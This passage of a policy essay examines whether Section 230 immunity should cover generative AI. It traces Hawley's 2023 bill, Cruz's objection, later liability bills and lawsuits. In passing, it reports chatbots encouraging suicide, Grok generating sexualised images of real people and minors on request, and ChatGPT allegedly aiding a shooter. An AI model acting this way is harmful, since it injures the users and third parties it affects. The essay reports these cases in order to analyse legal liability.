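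The comparison cannot isolate the effect of Section 230, because the two industries differ in too many other ways. A streaming service such as Spotify would have to buy licences from the owners of the recordings whatever the law said about hosting users' posts. Masnick admits that "many other factors" are involved. He also quotes an investor's figures for other sectors, which put the success rate at about 28% for software sold as an online service and 26.5% for mobile companies. Social media's success rate looks ordinary beside these, so music seems to be the exception.

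He also seems to have counted the two groups differently. For music, he went through the list by hand and accepted 12 of 158 venture-funded companies as successes, leaving out those sold at poor prices. He describes no similar check on the 5,554 social media companies. The music data contained 43 stock market listings and sales. Counting them all would give a success rate of about 15% for all the music companies in the data, or as much as 27% for the venture-funded ones. He was clearly right to exclude some, such as Apple, but much of the gap between 28% and 8% may come from how he sorted the companies.

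### Investment and Chinese competition

Huddleston argues that expressly removing Section 230 protection for AI or algorithms would likely deter investment in AI for moderation and user-generated content. This is plausible because investors dislike open-ended legal risk, but she doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Masnick gives investment figures for an earlier generation of internet companies. He says American companies were five times as likely as European ones, which had weaker protection, to raise more than $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise more than $100 million.

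Those ratios compare raw numbers of companies, and his data included more than twice as many American companies as European ones. Adjusting for that reduces the American advantage to about 2.6 times and 3.9 times. Part of the remaining advantage must come from Europe's venture capital industry, which, as he notes, started decades later and has always been smaller.

AI companies have attracted customers and capital without settled immunity. Inserra describes an "explosion" of AI products while predicting that many judges will not protect them. The industry might have grown faster with immunity, and a bill that ruled it out could have deterred some investors who were willing to accept uncertainty. Still, the growth makes it hard to argue that generative AI needed Section 230 to get started.

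According to American Action Forum, critics of the bill also said that it would harm American competitiveness in AI. Inserra makes the general argument, with China in mind, that constraining American companies would weaken American leadership without slowing foreign rivals or stopping bad actors. The point about rivals and bad actors is hard to dispute. The claim about American leadership assumes that liability for harmful output would slow American companies substantially, and that Chinese companies would escape it. A Chinese company serving Americans could face the same claims in American courts, although a plaintiff might struggle to collect. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services treat providers as responsible for the content, so Chinese companies do not have an immunity that American ones would lack.

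### Whether to reopen the law

Both Cato scholars would be wary even of a better-drafted bill. Inserra presents FOSTA-SESTA as a narrow reform that went further than its drafters intended, and Huddleston points to a bipartisan effort to end Section 230 altogether. They have some reason to worry about this bill's sponsor, Hawley, who posted in September 2025 that it was "Time to FULLY repeal Section 230".

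Congress can still regulate platforms without changing Section 230. American Action Forum recommends laws against specific harms, such as deepfakes, rather than a blanket rule for or against immunity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is one such law, and Inserra objects to it for much the same reasons he objects to FOSTA-SESTA.

Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, draws the opposite lesson from Section 230's history. Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee that Congress had protected an industry it could not yet understand, when 7% of Americans had internet access. He argued that broad immunity then kept courts from developing rules for the harms platforms caused, and that by the time those harms were clear, the law was almost impossible to change. He would have federal agencies set liability standards by category of risk, encourage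 independent audits, and require liability insurance. Insurance could partly answer the argument about legal costs, since such policies often pay for a defence, though small companies would have to afford the premiums.

Cato's scholars fear that one amendment would bring many more, while Carson thinks amendments hardly ever pass. The record is closer to his view, since Congress has added only one exception to Section 230's immunity in three decades. The rarity of amendments is a stronger reason to deny AI companies the new immunity Inserra wants for them than to pass a bill as broad as this one. A badly drawn exception could be just as hard to correct, and a startup that closed because of it would not reopen when Congress fixed the wording.

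## What became of the bill and of the question it raised

The Senate never held a recorded vote on the bill. Hawley and Blumenthal led a Judiciary subcommittee on technology, where they had questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman in May 2023. But when they introduced the bill on 14 June 2023, it was referred that day to the Commerce Committee instead. GovInfo (2023), the official federal record of the bill's progress, lists no later action. Blumenthal remained the only cosponsor.

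### The attempt to pass it without debate

In December Hawley tried to bypass the committee. He planned to "hotline" the bill, asking every senator's office in advance whether anyone objected to passing it without debate. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* mentions rumours of two such attempts in one week and another on the evening of Tuesday 12 December.

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organised the coalition letter of 11 December in response to this plan. The copy published by the R Street Institute (2023) lists ten organisations and one individual, Joshua Levine of American Action Forum. In its own announcement, TechFreedom also named the Association of Research Libraries, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and the Software & Information Industry Association. Cato is on neither list.

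The letter made an argument about state law that Cato's scholars had not made against the bill. In March 2023 a Texas legislator had proposed letting people sue online services that allowed residents to see information on obtaining abortion drugs. Section 230 would have blocked such a law. The letter argued that, under the bill, Texas could have enforced such a law against any service that offered users generative AI or moderated posts with it. The claim goes too far in covering every such service, and the First Amendment would still have been a defence. The argument is stronger for services that moderate with language models, and the letter pointed out that OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to help write and test moderation rules.

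### One objection

On Wednesday 13 December Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent to take the bill away from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately. His speech, in the Congressional Record (2023), was mostly about children. He said 58% of children had used generative AI in the past year and almost 30% had used it for anxiety or other mental health problems. He also described a chatbot that had asked a man why he had not killed himself sooner, and said the man then killed himself. He argued that parents should be able to sue AI companies as they can sue drug companies.

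Hawley also said that when he asked the companies' witnesses at Judiciary hearings whether Section 230 covered their AI, all of them said no. He offered this as a reason to pass the bill, though their answers also suggested that it would change little. He also cited a Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. Techdirt asked what legal claim the journalist could have brought, with or without immunity.

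Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected because the committee had heard no testimony on the bill and had not debated or amended it. He contrasted this with the Senate's 2017 sex-trafficking bill, which had 70 cosponsors and went through long debate in committee. He also said that American AI start-ups had attracted $38 billion that year, more than 14 times as much as Chinese ones, and that he wanted to keep that lead.

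Cruz agreed with Hawley that Section 230 was too broad. He wanted to take immunity away from large companies when they "censor" users, but feared that repealing the law outright would lead to more censorship. Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured simply letting people sue technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that he supported liability if it was "focused" and "targeted", but not "unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company". He called AI an "incredibly important area of innovation", which is a reason to protect the industry but does not explain why someone harmed by a chatbot should have a weaker claim than someone harmed by a social network.

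Some of Cruz's arguments resemble Cato's, especially on China and the removal of lawful speech, but there is no evidence that Cato influenced him. He did not mention Cato in his objection or in his reply to Hawley, and he held up as a model the sex-trafficking law that Inserra treats as a warning. Techdirt had heard the week before that either Cruz or Rand Paul might object, and that no Democrat was interested in doing so.

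One senator's objection was enough to block the bill because, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) explained, a bill can pass by unanimous consent only if no senator objects. The other senators did not record a position, so the episode reveals very little about how much support the bill had. Some accounts nevertheless describe a decision by the whole chamber. The tracker entry in Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, for example, describes a motion "to force a vote" that was "rejected by the Senate".

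The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists it as dead. Hawley does not appear to have introduced it again.

### New claims and full repeal

By then Hawley wanted more than an exception for AI. In September 2025 he called for the full repeal of Section 230, and later that month he joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, in introducing a bill on liability for AI. Unlike the 2023 bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a new claim, and it does not mention Section 230. People could sue an AI developer in federal court over:

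- careless design;
- inadequate instructions or warnings;
- a broken express warranty;
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous.

The bill counts damage to reputation as harm, so the dentist a chatbot falsely described as convicted of fraud could try to use it. If she challenged the chatbot's design, she would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

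Carson told the Commerce Committee in March 2026 that legislation from Hawley and Durbin "would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI". If he meant the AI LEAD Act, its text does not make that clear. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, interprets the bill as ruling out the immunity by treating AI systems as products. That reading is plausible for words a chatbot composes but less convincing for a post that a user wrote and an AI tool polished, because courts ask whether a claim treats the company as the publisher of someone else's information, whatever the plaintiff calls the claim. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us's tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, showed no further action by mid-2026.

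Senator Dick Durbin also wanted to repeal Section 230 altogether. His office's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) announced a bill with Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, that would end the law two years after enactment. According to California Insider's *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*, Hawley is a cosponsor, and the bill was before the Commerce Committee in February 2026. A House bill from Harriet Hageman of Wyoming would end Section 230 sooner, at the end of 2026.

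A supporter of the Senate bill said the delay would give Congress two years "to figure this out". Section 230 now stays as it is if Congress cannot agree, but under the bill it would disappear unless Congress agreed on a replacement. Its disappearance would end the argument over whether it covers chatbots, but only by removing protection from every website that carries users' posts.

On 18 March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), this draft too would repeal Section 230 after two years, and it would let people sue AI developers on grounds much like those in the AI LEAD Act. Blackburn had not formally introduced it by 20 March, when the firm wrote.

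The Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz, held its hearing on Section 230 the same day. Senators heard some of the testimony he had said was missing in 2023. Carson argued that the output of ChatGPT or Claude is plainly not information from "another" provider, but he still wanted Congress to say so, in case judges stretched the immunity as he thinks they did in *Zeran*. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety* reported that Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed keeping the immunity only for platforms that meet rules on privacy, transparency and interoperability (letting users of rival services connect). Cruz discussed his own forthcoming bill to stop government agencies from pressing platforms to remove speech.

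Senator Josh Hawley has made more progress with a narrower bill, the GUARD Act. His office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on 30 April. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Because it names particular harms, it is closer to the targeted approach Cruz asked for in 2023. None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026.

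### The White House on misuse by third parties

On 20 March 2026, two days after the hearing, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, highlights the recommendation that states should not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Tran, writing for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, thinks the recommendation would largely avoid the need to settle what Section 230 covers, because the new federal rule would protect developers directly.

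The recommendation, like Inserra's principle about speakers, works better when a user tricks a chatbot into writing a libel than when the chatbot invents one, as it did with the dentist's conviction. Many cases would fall between these two, since a chatbot's answer depends on both its design and what the user types. Tran expects developers to argue that some state safety rules punish them for what users do. A California law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis would probably survive that argument, because a company either has such procedures or does not. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting the safeguards would be easier to challenge. States might therefore write narrower laws even before any court had interpreted the federal one.

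### What the companies argued in court

The closest real case to the dentist's is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with an embezzlement scheme. According to Tran, OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose not to. OpenAI still won in May 2025, when a Georgia trial court ruled that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, no reasonable person could have taken the statement as fact. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court also saw OpenAI's work on reducing such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent.

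The ruling does not bind other courts, and its reasoning about warnings is open to question because companies sell chatbots partly as sources of information. Still, it shows that an AI company can defeat a defamation claim without immunity. It also partly supports Cato's argument about costs, because the case lasted about two years and OpenAI won at summary judgment rather than on an earlier motion to dismiss.

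In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product, and the companies relied on the First Amendment in their defense. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the suit continue without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", though she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive that output.

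Character.AI does not seem to have claimed immunity under Section 230. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, reports that Pete Furlong, a policy researcher who worked on the case against the company, said it had never done so. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* therefore seems mistaken in reporting that the judge rejected such a claim. The companies settled with Garcia in 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. They also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

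A judge let Garcia take an AI company to court even though Hawley's bill had not become law. Seventeen months earlier, in 2023, Hawley had told the Senate that parents did not have the power to do this.

Furlong takes Character.AI's silence about Section 230 as a sign that the company knew the defence would probably fail. Tran suggests the silence was more tactical, because AI companies would like protection from both Section 230 and the First Amendment and could lose both in a test case. Neither can know what the lawyers were thinking, and both explanations could be true.

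OpenAI now faces many suits of this kind. In one, a plaintiff whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The company has also relied on the First Amendment, which the plaintiff argued in October 2026 could not protect OpenAI's conduct. That month Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

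### The cases that might settle the question

The lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, are a better test of Section 230 because Grok works inside a social network, X. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes how users could tag Grok under somebody's photograph and ask it to "Remove her clothes", and Grok would reply publicly with the altered picture. Four people are suing over such images in a proposed class action. In a separate suit, three teenagers from Tennessee say Grok turned their photos into child sexual abuse material. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) suggests that the teenagers' case could test the boundaries of Section 230.

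A user asked for each picture, the company's AI made it and, in many cases, the company's network displayed it. The defence could argue that the user was responsible and the network only hosted the result. The material contribution standard from the Roommates.com case weighs against this defence, because Grok added the nudity that makes the picture unlawful. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have removed the immunity argument. Much of the litigation so far has concerned where to hold the trials. xAI wants the class action moved to Texas, and in July 2026 a judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of another woman's suit there, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

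X has also tried to use Section 230 against a Minnesota law on political deepfakes, in a challenge about hosting. FindLaw reports that the judge ruled in December 2025, without reaching the merits, that X lacked standing (the legal right to bring that challenge) before the state had enforced the law.

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, the question Congress left open in 2023. Nolan found no ruling on it by October 2025, and Tran wrote in April 2026 that no defendant had seriously raised it in a case over AI-generated text.

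An appeals court may now take longer to answer the question the bill raised. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), writing for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this will force services of every size through long and costly lawsuits. The ruling weakens the benefit Cato's scholars value most, an early end to a case. An AI company in California that raised Section 230 and lost would normally have to litigate to the end before it could appeal, and Character.AI settled long before that point.
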